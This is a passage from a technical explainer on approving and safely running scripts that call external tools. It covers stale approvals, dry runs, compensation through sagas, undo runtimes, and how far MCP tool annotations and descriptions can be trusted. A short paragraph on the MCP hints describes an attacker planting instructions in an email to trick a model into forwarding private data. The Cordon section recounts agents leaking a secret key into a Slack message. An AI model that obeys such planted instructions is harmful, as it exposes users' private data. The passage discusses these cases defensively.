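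Jiang and colleagues introduced changes while running ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine artificial pages and five real sites. On some pages, a pop-up or advertisement moved into the place the agent was about to click. On others, a value changed, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 after the agent was told to buy at $600 or less. In the remaining cases, a one-time password or puzzle expired.

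Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three resisted the moving layouts because they identified a button by its entry in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. If the button disappeared, the click failed instead of landing on something else. This is the browser equivalent of writing `ch_2` instead of `charges[1:]`. Identifying buttons this way didn't help when the price changed or the password expired, and all ten agents failed those cases.

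The researchers then gave one of the failing agents a monitor that cancels an action if the page changes while the model is thinking. The failures disappeared over ten runs of each case. A warning in the prompt had made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per action. It left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click, down from roughly ten seconds without the monitor.

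An attacker who controls the page could still aim for the remaining gap. If the model's thinking time is spread evenly between a and b seconds, and the gap lasts w seconds, the best chance of hitting it with one timed change is w/(b − a). With thinking times of 10 to 15 seconds and a gap of 0.13 seconds, that chance is 0.13/5, or 2.6 percent. In 1,000 real attempts at each of two timings, the attack succeeded twice at one timing and three times at the other.

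These failure rates come from pages that changed at a bad moment, mostly because the researchers scheduled the changes, so they don't estimate how often a shopper's agent buys at the wrong price. Some of the real-site failures were also mild, such as reporting a share price that was a few seconds old. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor will stop for harmless changes such as a refreshed advertisement, but they did not measure how often this happens or how many tasks it leaves unfinished. A script that calls an API doesn't depend on page layout, but the prices and passwords it uses still go out of date.

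### Fresh checks, locks and repeated approval

A company can handle the four hours between approval and execution in several ways, whose drawbacks differ more when a script makes hundreds of calls. For example, a script might refund 300 duplicate charges on different invoices.

Checking at each write adds little time. Conditional requests add no calls if the script already contains the 300 IDs and tags, though the reviewer then gets a much longer script or an attached list. Reservations add calls to the approval service. In Santos-Grueiro's test on two cloud machines in one zone, checking an approval, issuing the reservation and using it took about 57 milliseconds, which would add about 17 seconds to 300 refunds made in a row. Services further apart would take longer. The reservations also have to be requested one at a time, just before each refund. When sixteen workers shared a single client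 program, about a third of a second typically passed between receiving a reservation and using it, so almost all the reservations that lasted a tenth of a second expired before they were used.

A more serious drawback is that checks can refuse harmless work. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its write changed the version the other fifteen had named. When each worker had its own record and reservations lasted ten seconds, all of them succeeded. In another test, checking a counter that covered the whole service blocked all nine harmless requests, while checking only the facts behind each change allowed all nine. For the batch, each refund should depend on its own charge, not on the customer's whole account. A script that has to change one record several times can use the new tag that some services return after each write, so that only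 somebody else's change causes a refusal.

Locking prevents changes rather than detecting them. bugfactory's *Using the If-Match Header to Avoid Collisions* calls locking "often overkill" because it blocks other people's updates while the lock lasts. A lock on 300 charges from 10:00 to 14:00 would have stopped the colleague from helping the customer at 11:30, and a crashed script could leave the charges locked until someone intervened. Locking also requires a service that offers locks to outside callers, and a lock on the charges doesn't protect against a withdrawn approval. Locks work well for the few milliseconds in which a service checks and writes. Browsers don't offer even these brief locks, so Jiang and colleagues suggest a way to freeze part of a page briefly, or to submit a click together with a condition.

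Shortening the approval window needs no cooperation from the service. If each of n charges changes independently at a rate r per hour, the chance that at least one changes within T hours is

```
1 − e^(−n·r·T)
```

Suppose that one charge in a thousand changes each hour. For a single refund, a four-hour wait carries a 0.4 percent risk that the charge changes. For the batch of 300, the risk that at least one charge changes is 70 percent, and running the script within ten minutes of approval reduces it to 5 percent. An approval window that is reasonable for one call can therefore be too long for a large script. A short window also has to cover the script's running time, and it makes overnight jobs impossible unless somebody is awake to approve them.

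Reviewing everything again just before the run is the slowest option. At 20 seconds per charge, 300 charges take an hour and 40 minutes, and the first ones reviewed could change in that time. Reviewers who see the same list twice may also stop reading it carefully.

Repeated review makes more sense for the exceptions. At the illustrative rate, about one of the 300 charges would change in four hours. The script can refund the other 299 under conditional requests and send the refused one back to the reviewer. This works because the refunds are independent. If later steps rely on earlier ones, the script should stop at the first refusal. Before each refund, the script still needs to check separately that the approval hasn't been withdrawn, because all 300 tags could match after the reviewer has changed their mind.

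## What dry runs reveal and what can be undone

Before approving the refund script at 10:00, the reviewer could check what it would do if it ran immediately. Some services offer a dry run, which previews or validates a call without its lasting effects. What a dry run checks varies widely between products, and even a detailed preview reflects conditions at 10:00, which may have changed by the time the script runs at 14:00. If the real run still goes wrong, the company has to undo what it can.

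### Four previews and what they compute

Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, can preview its changes in unusual detail. An engineer describes in a file the servers, networks and databases a company should have, and Terraform makes the API calls that create or change them. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the preview reads the current state of the remote objects, compares it with the file, and proposes changes that would make the two match.

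The proposal can include actions that the engineer's file doesn't show. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the engineer changes the value of one secret key, and the plan lists two actions, "delete" and "create", because Terraform can't update the affected resource in place. That resource only generates a random name, so nothing is lost, but the same two actions on a database could destroy its contents.

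Some values, such as a new server's identifier and the data-centre zone it will run in, don't exist until the real run. Terraform prints "(known after apply)" in their place and marks them in a field called `after_unknown`, so a reviewing program can tell which values are missing. Other gaps are harder to see. Engineers can save time by stopping Terraform from reading remote objects, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. IBM, which owns HashiCorp, notes that newer versions report changes made outside Terraform only if they relate to something it proposes to modify.

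The engineer can save a plan and apply it later. Terraform then makes only the listed changes, without another approval prompt. An answer to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, on HashiCorp's forum, explains that Terraform keeps its own record of the infrastructure, with a serial number that rises each time the record changes. Terraform rejects a saved plan as stale if its serial number differs from the current one. This test doesn't check the cloud itself, so if a colleague resizes a server through the cloud provider's website after the plan is ready, the serial number stays the same and the plan still passes.

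Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, can preview a single request. Its central server stores records of what should be running, and other components act on those records. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* describes a dry run in which the server fills in default values, validates the record and runs its admission checks, but doesn't store the result. The components that would start the program never receive the record, so the dry run can't show that the program would crash soon after starting.

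The admission checks complicate this, because some of them are webhooks to outside programs that a company has added. Such a program might write to its own database each time the server consults it. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) therefore says that the server processes a dry run only if developers have declared that every one of these programs causes no side effects on dry runs. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* specifies that the server otherwise rejects the whole request with status 400. It also names built-in checks that could have side effects, including one that creates a missing namespace (a named section of the system). The declaration is another tool contract, so a dry run can still change something if a developer makes it wrongly.

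Amazon Web Services offers a much narrower check called DryRun. For EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, AWS says the option tests whether the caller has the required permissions. EC2 returns an error either way, `DryRunOperation` if the permissions suffice and `UnauthorizedOperation` if they don't, so a script that treats every error as a failure will misread a successful check. For KMS, which manages encryption keys, AWS also reports invalid parameters. Kinesis, a data-streaming service, gained the option on 1 September 2026. There it checks whether a request would succeed, without reading or writing any data, according to Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026).

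A database transaction allows the most realistic dry run. It groups changes so that all of them become permanent if the user commits or all are discarded if the user rolls back. An engineer can run the real statements, inspect the resulting data and then roll back. The database executes the same code as in a real run, including most triggers, and each statement runs on the data as changed by the earlier ones.

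Running a plan inside a database transaction and then rolling it back can still leave effects behind and miss errors. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the counters that number new records don't go back after a rollback. Checks that the database postpones until commit never run, and if a trigger has contacted another system, the rollback can't recall the message. While the transaction is open, other users may have to wait for the records it has changed. Customers of a payment service can't use this method, because the service won't let them open transactions in its database.

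### The refund script in preview

Here is what each style of preview could tell the reviewer if the payment service offered it.

| Style of preview | What it could show at 10:00 | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan | A refund of $120 from ch_2, with the refund's own ID still unknown | Anything that changes after 10:00 |
| Kubernetes dry run | The refund request is valid, and its default amount is $120 | Whatever the service does after storing a refund |
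| EC2 DryRun | The token may issue refunds | Which charge, and how much |
| Rolled-back transaction | The refund, and the loyalty points that a trigger takes back | Checks at commit, and effects in other systems |

A Terraform-style preview can run the script's first line for real because that line only reads. The preview gets ch_1 and ch_2, applies the rule `charges[1:]` and reports that the script would refund ch_2. The reviewer now knows which charge would be refunded, which the text didn't show, and would also notice if the list came back in the wrong order.

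But if the $80 purchase is added to the invoice at noon, the script refunds it at 14:00 along with ch_2. The reviewer can prevent this by approving the previewed ID instead of the rule, ideally with a conditional request. The script then contains a fixed action, as a saved Terraform plan does.

The preview also can't include the accounting program's reminder email, because the payment service sends its webhook only after a real refund and has no information about what happens next.

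A dry run can mislead if the script checks its own work. Suppose the developer adds a line that lists the charges again after the refund and emails the customer only if ch_2 appears as refunded. In the dry run, no refund has happened, so the check fails and the preview reports that the script would send no email, although the real run sends one. For a preview to be correct, its later steps have to see the changes that earlier steps would have made. A database transaction allows this, and so can a simulated service.

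### Simulated services

ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2023) started a line of work in which a language model simulates tools by reading a tool's description and an agent's call, then writing a plausible reply. Researchers can use this to test an agent on tasks such as bank transfers or controlling door locks without building those tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 percent of the failures ToolEmu found could have occurred with real tools, so about three in ten were probably products of the simulation.

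Later simulators learn from recorded traffic. Guo and colleagues (2025) trained MirrorAPI on requests and replies from more than 7,000 real interfaces and tested how well it reproduced the replies. This test is reasonable for a weather lookup, where only the reply matters. For a refund, a simulator could return the correct success message and still miss side effects such as the webhook or the change in loyalty points.

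Other simulators, including LIMBO, follow hand-written rules and record every effect, so they could run the refund-then-check script correctly. How well they match a real service depends on those rules. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that production systems have more simultaneous users and more variable delays than the mock payment and cloud services in UndoBench. A provider's own test environment can also differ from its live service. Checkout.com's idempotency keys, for example, expire sooner in its test environment.

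A simulator can't predict what invoice INV-7 will contain at 14:00, but it can run the script against a hundred invented invoices, some of which will have a legitimate third charge. A preview at 10:00 would have shown a correct refund and would not have revealed that the script mishandles such a charge.

### Effects that can wait and effects that can be offset

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines a side effect as reversible only if the software can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot without anyone else's cooperation. A database transaction that can be rolled back qualifies, but sending an email doesn't, and neither does deleting a file from a remote store that the software doesn't control, even if the store's owner keeps backups.

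Many business effects can't be erased, but a company can try to offset them with a later action, called a compensation, such as refunding a charge. Some effects that can't be undone can still be delayed. For example, a program can easily hold an email until everything else has succeeded.

| Effect | Before it happens | After it happens |
|---|---|---|
| New row in the company's own database | Keep it in an open transaction | Restore the old data |
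| Charge to a card | Hold the request | Refund it |
| Refund to a card | Hold the request | Ask the customer to pay again |
| Email to a customer | Hold the message | Send a correction |
| Webhook from the payment service | Hold the refund that triggers it | Depends on the system that received it |

A program can hold a call only if no later step needs its reply. If a script books a hotel room and then emails the booking number, the program can't hold the booking, because the number doesn't exist until the room is booked. In the refund script, no later line uses the reply to the email, so a program could hold the email with little downside. It could hold the refunds too, but then the script couldn't check whether they succeeded before it ends.

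### How a saga works

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a systematic form of compensation in *Sagas* (1987). They were concerned with database transactions that ran for hours and kept other users waiting. Their solution was to split the long transaction into short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. Each short transaction that might later need offsetting has a compensating transaction, C. The system then aims for one of two histories:

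```
T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ                      everything succeeds
T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁               step j + 1 fails, so the system compensates in reverse order
```

Here is a script that sells a place on a training course in this way:

```python
undo = []
try:
    charge = payments.create_charge(invoice="INV-9", amount=120, key="charge-INV-9")
    undo.append(lambda: payments.refund(charge.id))
    seat = courses.reserve_seat(course="C-3", customer="K-5")
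    undo.append(lambda: courses.cancel_seat(seat.id))
    badges.order(seat=seat.id)
except Exception:
    for step in reversed(undo): step()
    raise
```

After each successful step, the script adds the matching compensation to a list. If the badge company rejects the order, the script cancels the seat, refunds the $120 and reports the error.

A refund does not return the customer's account to its earlier state. The bank statement shows both a charge and a refund. Until the refund arrived, perhaps several days later, the customer had $120 less to spend, and another payment may have failed because of it. The payment company may also keep its fee. Li therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it. Other people can also see the intermediate state. If the script took the last seat in a course and then released it, anyone who looked in between would have found the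 course full and might have booked elsewhere.

A reviewer can find two mistakes in this code. If `cancel_seat` raises an error, the loop stops and the customer never gets the refund. If `create_charge` takes the money but times out because its reply is lost, Python jumps to the `except` line before the script has added the refund to the list, so the script compensates nothing and the customer has paid for a seat that doesn't exist. Adding the refund to the list earlier wouldn't help, because the script doesn't have the charge's ID yet. It first has to find out what happened, for instance by repeating the request with the same idempotency key.

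Compensations are themselves external calls, so they can time out, run twice or arrive late. The state they act on may also have changed since the original call. For example, a company can take back loyalty points only if the customer hasn't spent them.

### Reviewing after the fact

Some researchers have suggested relying on undo to reduce the review needed beforehand. GoEX (Patil and colleagues, 2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will perform it. Its proposed runtime, the software that executes an agent's calls, would act first and let the user check afterwards. The user could undo an action where possible, and the runtime would limit the potential damage from actions that can't be undone.

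The argument is persuasive for a database that the company controls, where the reviewer can inspect the changed rows and roll them back. It is much weaker for the refund script, because the money is already on its way to the customer by the time anybody sees that the wrong charge was refunded. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which considers standard procedures for undoing what agents do, also points out that somebody has to monitor and approve the requests to undo, and that the burden of poor supervision shifts to whoever operates the procedure.

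### Runtimes that hold effects until the end

More recent runtimes combine compensation with holding effects back. Edward Chang and Longling Geng's *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to plans shared among several language-model agents, checks the agents' work, and keeps a lasting record of it. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that SagaLLM gives up strict all-or-nothing execution and isolation between tasks, so others may see its half-finished work.

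Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested a runtime that treats each effect according to whether it can be reversed. Their example is an agent that books a holiday:

1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car. Atomix lets these calls run at once, since it can cancel the reservations later, sometimes for a fee.
2. The agent sends a confirmation email. Atomix stores the message and replies that it is in the queue.
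3. Once every call has returned, the surrounding program seals the transaction, which means that nobody can add to it.
4. Atomix waits for earlier work on the same reservations to finish, and checks that nobody has changed the data the agent relied on.
5. If all is well, Atomix sends the email and accepts the reservations as final. Otherwise, it discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

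To test the email step, the researchers connected Atomix and several alternatives to a real mail and webhook receiver. They made the task fail in five ways, 100 times each, and counted the emails that should not have been sent.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel (each tool prepares, then confirms or cancels) | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
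| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No transaction | 500 |
| Atomix, with the email labelled as the wrong type | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails. The saga's result follows from its design, because it sends each email as soon as the agent asks and cannot recall it. Atomix depends on a developer to label each tool correctly, and in the last row, one wrong label removes most of the protection. The two other methods with no invalid emails needed more code for each tool, 50 and 30 lines compared with 17 for Atomix.

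Atomix's advantage was smaller in a test of recovery, in which GPT-4.1 attempted 30 retail customer-service tasks and each call had a 30 percent chance of a fault. Mohammadi and colleagues counted a task as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or unresolved effects. Atomix achieved this in 17 tasks and replay from a checkpoint in 16, a statistical tie. The other methods achieved it in at most 7 percent of tasks. When four agents worked on two shared orders in another test, Atomix completed 84 percent of runs cleanly, compared with 82 percent for a simpler method that rechecks the data just before committing. The researchers wrote their own versions of all the alternatives, so these figures compare techniques rather than finished products.

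For one short script, a developer can get much of this protection without a special runtime by checking the refund first and sending the email last. The runtime helps more when a script makes many kinds of calls or shares records with other programs. Even then, it can't guarantee that two irreversible effects either both happen or both don't. If it sends one email and the mail service rejects the next, it can only report which one went out.

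### Checking the whole task before release

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the delay to examine a task as a whole. It runs changes to local files in a separate copy and puts external calls in an outbox. It also records which results influenced which later actions. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log and drafts a Slack message. Each step looks routine, but Cordon can trace the message back to the key and block the message before it is sent.

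The separate copy also works as a dry run for local commands. For example, a sandbox would permit a cleanup command that stays inside the agent's allowed folder. Cordon runs the command on the copy, finds that it deletes more files than the policy allows, and discards the result. The outbox does not provide a dry run for outside services. It shows that a script is about to request a refund, but not what the payment company will do with the request.

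The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows designed to end in a harmful effect, with an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent caused the effect every time. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 cases, detected 5 after the damage and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers built the test cases and the versions of the rival defences themselves, and the cases cover the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well Cordon handles risks its designers didn't consider.

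After a crash, Cordon can restore local files automatically. It resends an external call that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt never completed. Otherwise, the call goes to a person for checking or to a compensation step. Cordon's operator then doesn't know whether the call completed, just as the author of a script doesn't know after a timeout.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar boundary between what can and cannot be undone. It lets a stuck agent return to an earlier point, restoring both its files and its conversation. On 82 engineering tasks, the system completed more than any of the three alternatives with both models tested. However, it does not undo requests to outside services. If the agent returns to a point before it issued a refund, the customer keeps the money, and the restored conversation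 no longer contains the call.

An agent in that position may issue the refund again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that agents tend to word their requests slightly differently after a restore, so a service treats them as new ones. An approved script whose arguments and key are constants largely avoids this problem. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers expose any way to roll back.

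### When a change stops halfway

A call can also fail partway through, leaving a state that the script wasn't written to handle and its reviewer didn't expect. UndoBench tests this case as well as lost replies, where Sah and colleagues found so many duplicates. They ran each task twice with the same settings, once normally and once with a fault, to distinguish agents that can't do the task from agents that can't recover. In their main study of lost replies, two small open models succeeded in 84 percent of the normal runs. When a normal run succeeded, the matching run with a fault succeeded only 47 percent of the time.

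Recovery depends heavily on when the fault occurs. The next table shows how often the agent recovered in four workflows where one operation makes several changes, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. It includes only tasks that the agent could complete without a fault.

| Recovery method | Fault before any change | Fault halfway through | Change complete, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
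| Attach an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Keep a local log of calls | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then repeat | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If a call fails before changing anything, repeating it is harmless and the methods perform alike. If it fails halfway through, an idempotency key for each call doesn't help, because it can't repair a half-finished operation. Checking the remote state before retrying worked in only one of the four workflows, a cloud deployment, where the agent found the new version of a service already in place and went on to direct traffic to it. In the other three, the agent got nothing it could use from the check. For example, an interrupted Git operation left a lock file that blocked every further attempt, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it. A partial file upload didn't show up in the check, so the agent uploaded the file again.

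UndoBench does not test undoing, despite its name. Sah and colleagues left out sagas because the study's rules gave the recovery software no ready-made inverse actions, and they didn't test faults that occur during compensation. They added the check-first method after planning the main study. The results do show that a half-finished operation requires a way to see the intermediate state and a permitted action that repairs it.

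An approved script can take that repair action only if its author anticipated the state. The refund script's author would need to ask the payment company whether a refund can stop partway, for example with the money returned but the charge not marked as refunded. If it can, the script should stop on any status it doesn't recognise and hold the email until someone has checked the charge.

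## Whether tool descriptions match what the tools do

A script's author can ask the payment company whether a refund can stop partway, but for most questions the author and the reviewer rely on what the company has written about its tools. In MCP, this is the tool definition, which contains a name, a list of accepted inputs, usually a plain-language description, and any machine-readable hints about behaviour that the developer has added. The language model that writes the script works from the same definition and normally can't see the server's code.

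MCP servers list their tool definitions in a standard format, and many developers publish the code, so researchers have been able to check thousands of tools at once. Most of their results are about the tools themselves, so they apply whether an agent calls a tool directly or a script calls it.

### The four behaviour hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has included behaviour hints, also called annotations, since its March 2025 revision. A March 2026 post by the MCP project explains what each hint means, how a client (an application that calls tools) might use it, and what the client should assume if it is missing.

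| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if missing | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, not a closed set of data | True | Check its output for untrusted content |

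By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints may destroy data and is unsafe to call twice.

In the refund script, `list_charges` is clearly read-only, but `refund` is harder to label. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and a refund adds a record without deleting anything, so a developer could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false. A reviewer worried about money leaving the company would disagree. `idempotentHint` has a single value for the whole tool, although full refunds may be idempotent and partial refunds are not. The only safe value is false, even though a full refund might be safe to repeat.

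*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways in which external effects can go wrong, such as a duplicated payment or a refund for a charge that never happened. Preventing these failures requires capabilities that include recognising repeats of one operation, finding out whether a call took effect, and offsetting or holding back an effect. The four hints can't fully express any of the capabilities the paper lists, so a developer can fill in every hint truthfully and still leave a script's author without a safe way to handle a timeout.

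### Why the specification treats hints as untrusted

Developers write the hints for their own tools, and nothing in the protocol checks them. A tool marked read-only can still delete files. When the project considered the original proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the project made every annotation a hint. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them. The documentation for MCP's Java kit, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position and tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

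A reviewer can take a destructive hint seriously whoever wrote it, because a developer has little to gain from falsely marking a tool as destructive. A read-only hint requires more trust in its author, since a false one could lead a client to skip a confirmation. Companies that run their own servers can reasonably use such hints to set policy, but the post notes that most clients treat any installed server as trusted and make no finer distinctions.

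The post also distinguishes hints from contracts. If a rule works only when the annotation is true, the project recommends enforcing it some other way, such as through the authorization layer or a sandbox. For the refund script's first line, a read-only hint on `list_charges` is useful, but a token that can't issue refunds is a much better safeguard.

Hints also describe one tool at a time, while the danger may come from a combination. A tool that searches a user's email is fairly harmless by itself. If the same session includes a tool that sends messages, an attacker could plant instructions in an email that trick the model into forwarding private data. A reviewer can assess this risk more easily with a script than with an agent, because the script shows which tools it combines and which results it passes on.

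The current revision, of 28 July 2026, changes none of this. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), annotations are still optional, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The project's list of changes since November 2025 includes no changes to the hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An interest group is discussing six proposals for new or modified annotations, but its Model Context Protocol charter only allows it to make recommendations. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

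### How many tools have hints

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, measured how often developers supply annotations. A census of the official registry in August 2026 found 24,135 servers. Of these, 7,258 run on the user's own machine and are published through npm, a distribution service for JavaScript packages. Afsar drew 400 of those 7,258 at random. A program tried to start each one once and requested its list of tools, without supplying credentials or calling any tool.

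Only 195 of the 400 servers completed the opening exchange; 53 needed credentials, and 150 failed to start. The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8 percent had no annotations. In a set of well-known servers that Afsar chose by hand, the figure was 41.5 percent. That set was small, with 16 working servers out of 24, but one would expect a lower figure there, since the people who maintain reference servers are more likely to annotate them.

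Developers annotated either all the tools on a server (72 servers) or none of them (122), so a missing hint is evidence of the developer's habits but tells us almost nothing about the particular tool. The share of tools without annotations depends heavily on a few large servers. One server offered 300 tools, nearly 11 percent of the total, so its developer's choice alone could move that share by nearly 11 percentage points. Of the servers with tools, 63 percent had no annotations.

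All 2,766 definitions had valid schemas, the formal descriptions of a tool's inputs. Machines can check this easily, and developers' software seems to take care of it. A valid schema for `refund` guarantees that the tool's inputs are described in the correct form, but not that the tool refunds the charge it receives. The specification's rule for outputs has the same limit. If a developer publishes a schema for the results, the server must return results that fit it, but a report of the wrong refund can still fit.

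Afsar's sample excludes remote servers, which include most of the services that a payment company would host itself. Trofimov and Novikov collected 98,291 tools from the remote servers they could reach. `destructiveHint` was present on 65.8 percent of these tools but applied to only 12.9 percent, because it has no meaning for a read-only tool. It marked 3.1 percent as destructive. One publisher dominates the collection, so these percentages may reflect that publisher's template more than the habits of developers in general. Neither study shows whether the hints are correct, because neither called the tools.

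### What applications do with the hints

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, studied destructive tools, which they defined as tools that could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry and had language models read the source of tools that looked destructive. They estimated that 70 percent of destructive tools had neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step on the server, though the 95 percent interval is wide, from 43 to 88 percent. About another 20 percent had only the annotation.

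Under MCP's pessimistic defaults, a missing annotation should do no harm, because a careful client would ask the user anyway. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 popular open-source applications and development kits to check how they handle approval. By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call and 7 asked the user first. In these 39, a destructive hint had no effect. Of the other two, Qwen Code let a language model decide, and Codex CLI decided from the annotations.

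Read-only hints have slightly more influence. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, asks the user to confirm most tool calls, but not calls to tools marked read-only, so a tool falsely marked read-only can run without confirmation.

Some server developers seem to expect more than this from clients. A maintainer of a server for mapping software turned off its confirmation step by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Yao and colleagues compared sampled destructive tools with 25 applications and found that neither side enforced approval in 60.7 percent of the combinations.

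That share would fall to 5.4 percent if every application asked the user unless the tool was annotated as read-only or non-destructive. In the remaining combinations, the developer had declared a destructive tool safe. Some developers may have been careless, but others may have followed MCP's distinction between destructive and additive changes, under which sending a message could count as safe. With this policy, applications would also ask the user in 82.6 percent of the combinations involving harmless tools, up from 32.5 percent.

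These applications handle one call at a time, and Yao and colleagues didn't test scripts. Under that policy, a batch of 300 refunds would produce 300 questions, and few people would read them all. A reviewer can instead apply the same rule before the script runs, by assuming that every line that calls a tool without a trusted read-only hint may change something.

### Comparing descriptions with code

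A description in ordinary language can tell a reviewer far more than four true-or-false values, but it can also be wrong in more ways. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the two for 2,214 servers written in Python. For a tool T, they call the functions that its definition describes F_claimed and those in its code F_actual. E_claimed and E_actual are the corresponding sets of effects on the environment. The tool is inconsistent if

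```
F_claimed ≠ F_actual, or E_actual is not a subset of E_claimed
```

A tool's function has to match its description exactly, but its effects only have to stay within those the description discloses. A tool can therefore meet the requirement on effects even if its description warns of an effect that never occurs. Contracts in program verification follow the same principle.

Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven types, and illustrate them with variations on a tool that searches files:

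| Type | What the description offers | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search of local files | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search of local and cloud files | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search of local files | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| Undeclared resource use | Search of local files | Indexes the whole disk first |
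| Undeclared state change | Search of local files | Also opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Undeclared data leak | Search of local files | Also uploads the search terms |

The last three are undeclared side effects. The researchers found a state change in a tool whose description mentions only saving generated code to a file. The tool also makes the file executable by setting its permissions to `0o755`. Another tool is described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but its code uploads the PDF to an outside company.

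### How the checker works and how often it is right

Their program, DCIChecker, works in four steps:

1. It finds each tool in the server's code and extracts the name, inputs and description.
2. It gathers the tool's main function, the functions in the same project that it calls, down to three levels, and a list of sensitive operations such as network requests.
3. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and code are consistent. In a separate prompt, it asks whether they are inconsistent.
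4. If the answers differ, a third prompt compares the reasons behind them and decides.

The program never runs the tool. The researchers tested the program's accuracy by checking 400 pairs of descriptions and code by hand. Precision is the share of reported inconsistencies that were real, and recall is the share of real inconsistencies that the program reported.

| Prompts used | Precision | Recall |
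|---|---|---|
| "Is it consistent?" only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| "Is it inconsistent?" only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with a third to settle disagreements | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The same model missed more than half the inconsistencies when the prompt asked it to confirm that there were none. Asking a language model to look for mismatches is therefore a better way to vet a tool before approving a script, even though it produces some false alarms.

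The recall of 97.5 percent is too high for the whole collection. DCIChecker had marked half of the 400 sampled pairs inconsistent and half consistent, but in the full collection it marked about eight times as many consistent as inconsistent. It missed 5 real inconsistencies among the 200 sampled pairs it had marked consistent, or 2.5 percent. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 among the 15,123 tools it marked consistent in the full collection. With roughly 1,830 correct detections, its recall would be about 83 percent. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five errors, but the true number of inconsistencies is probably somewhat higher than the published one.

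### How many descriptions are wrong

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools and marked 1,907 (9.93 percent) as inconsistent with their descriptions. The total includes 2,170 tools with no description. Among the 17,030 that had one, it marked 11.2 percent as inconsistent. Correcting for missed cases and false alarms would raise the share to about 13 percent.

About a third of servers had at least one tool whose description didn't match its behavior, but the 8 percent with three or more such tools accounted for 60 percent of all cases. A reviewer who finds one wrong description on a server therefore has good reason to distrust the others.

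Mismatched functions made up 75.2 percent of the cases and undeclared side effects 24.8 percent. Overclaimed functions were the largest single type, at 35.4 percent. Many of these descriptions probably include features that the developer planned but never built, and a script that relies on one will often fail visibly or return too little.

Some overclaims are more dangerous. One tool submits orders to a cryptocurrency exchange and, according to its description, has a confirmation prompt that "requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submits the order directly. A reviewer who believed the description might approve a script that doesn't pause before the order, assuming the tool would. Similarly, a tool described as querying a salary database "safely" runs any database command it receives and makes the changes permanent.

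Undeclared side effects are rarer, at about 470 tools, or just under 3 percent of those with a description. This probably undercounts the tools that do something unexpected to the outside world, because the researchers assigned each case to one main type. The PDF upload is labeled as an overclaimed function and a data leak, and a tool that deletes a file instead of finding it would count as a misclaimed function. The hand check measured only whether each pair was consistent, so it gives no error rate for the assigned types.

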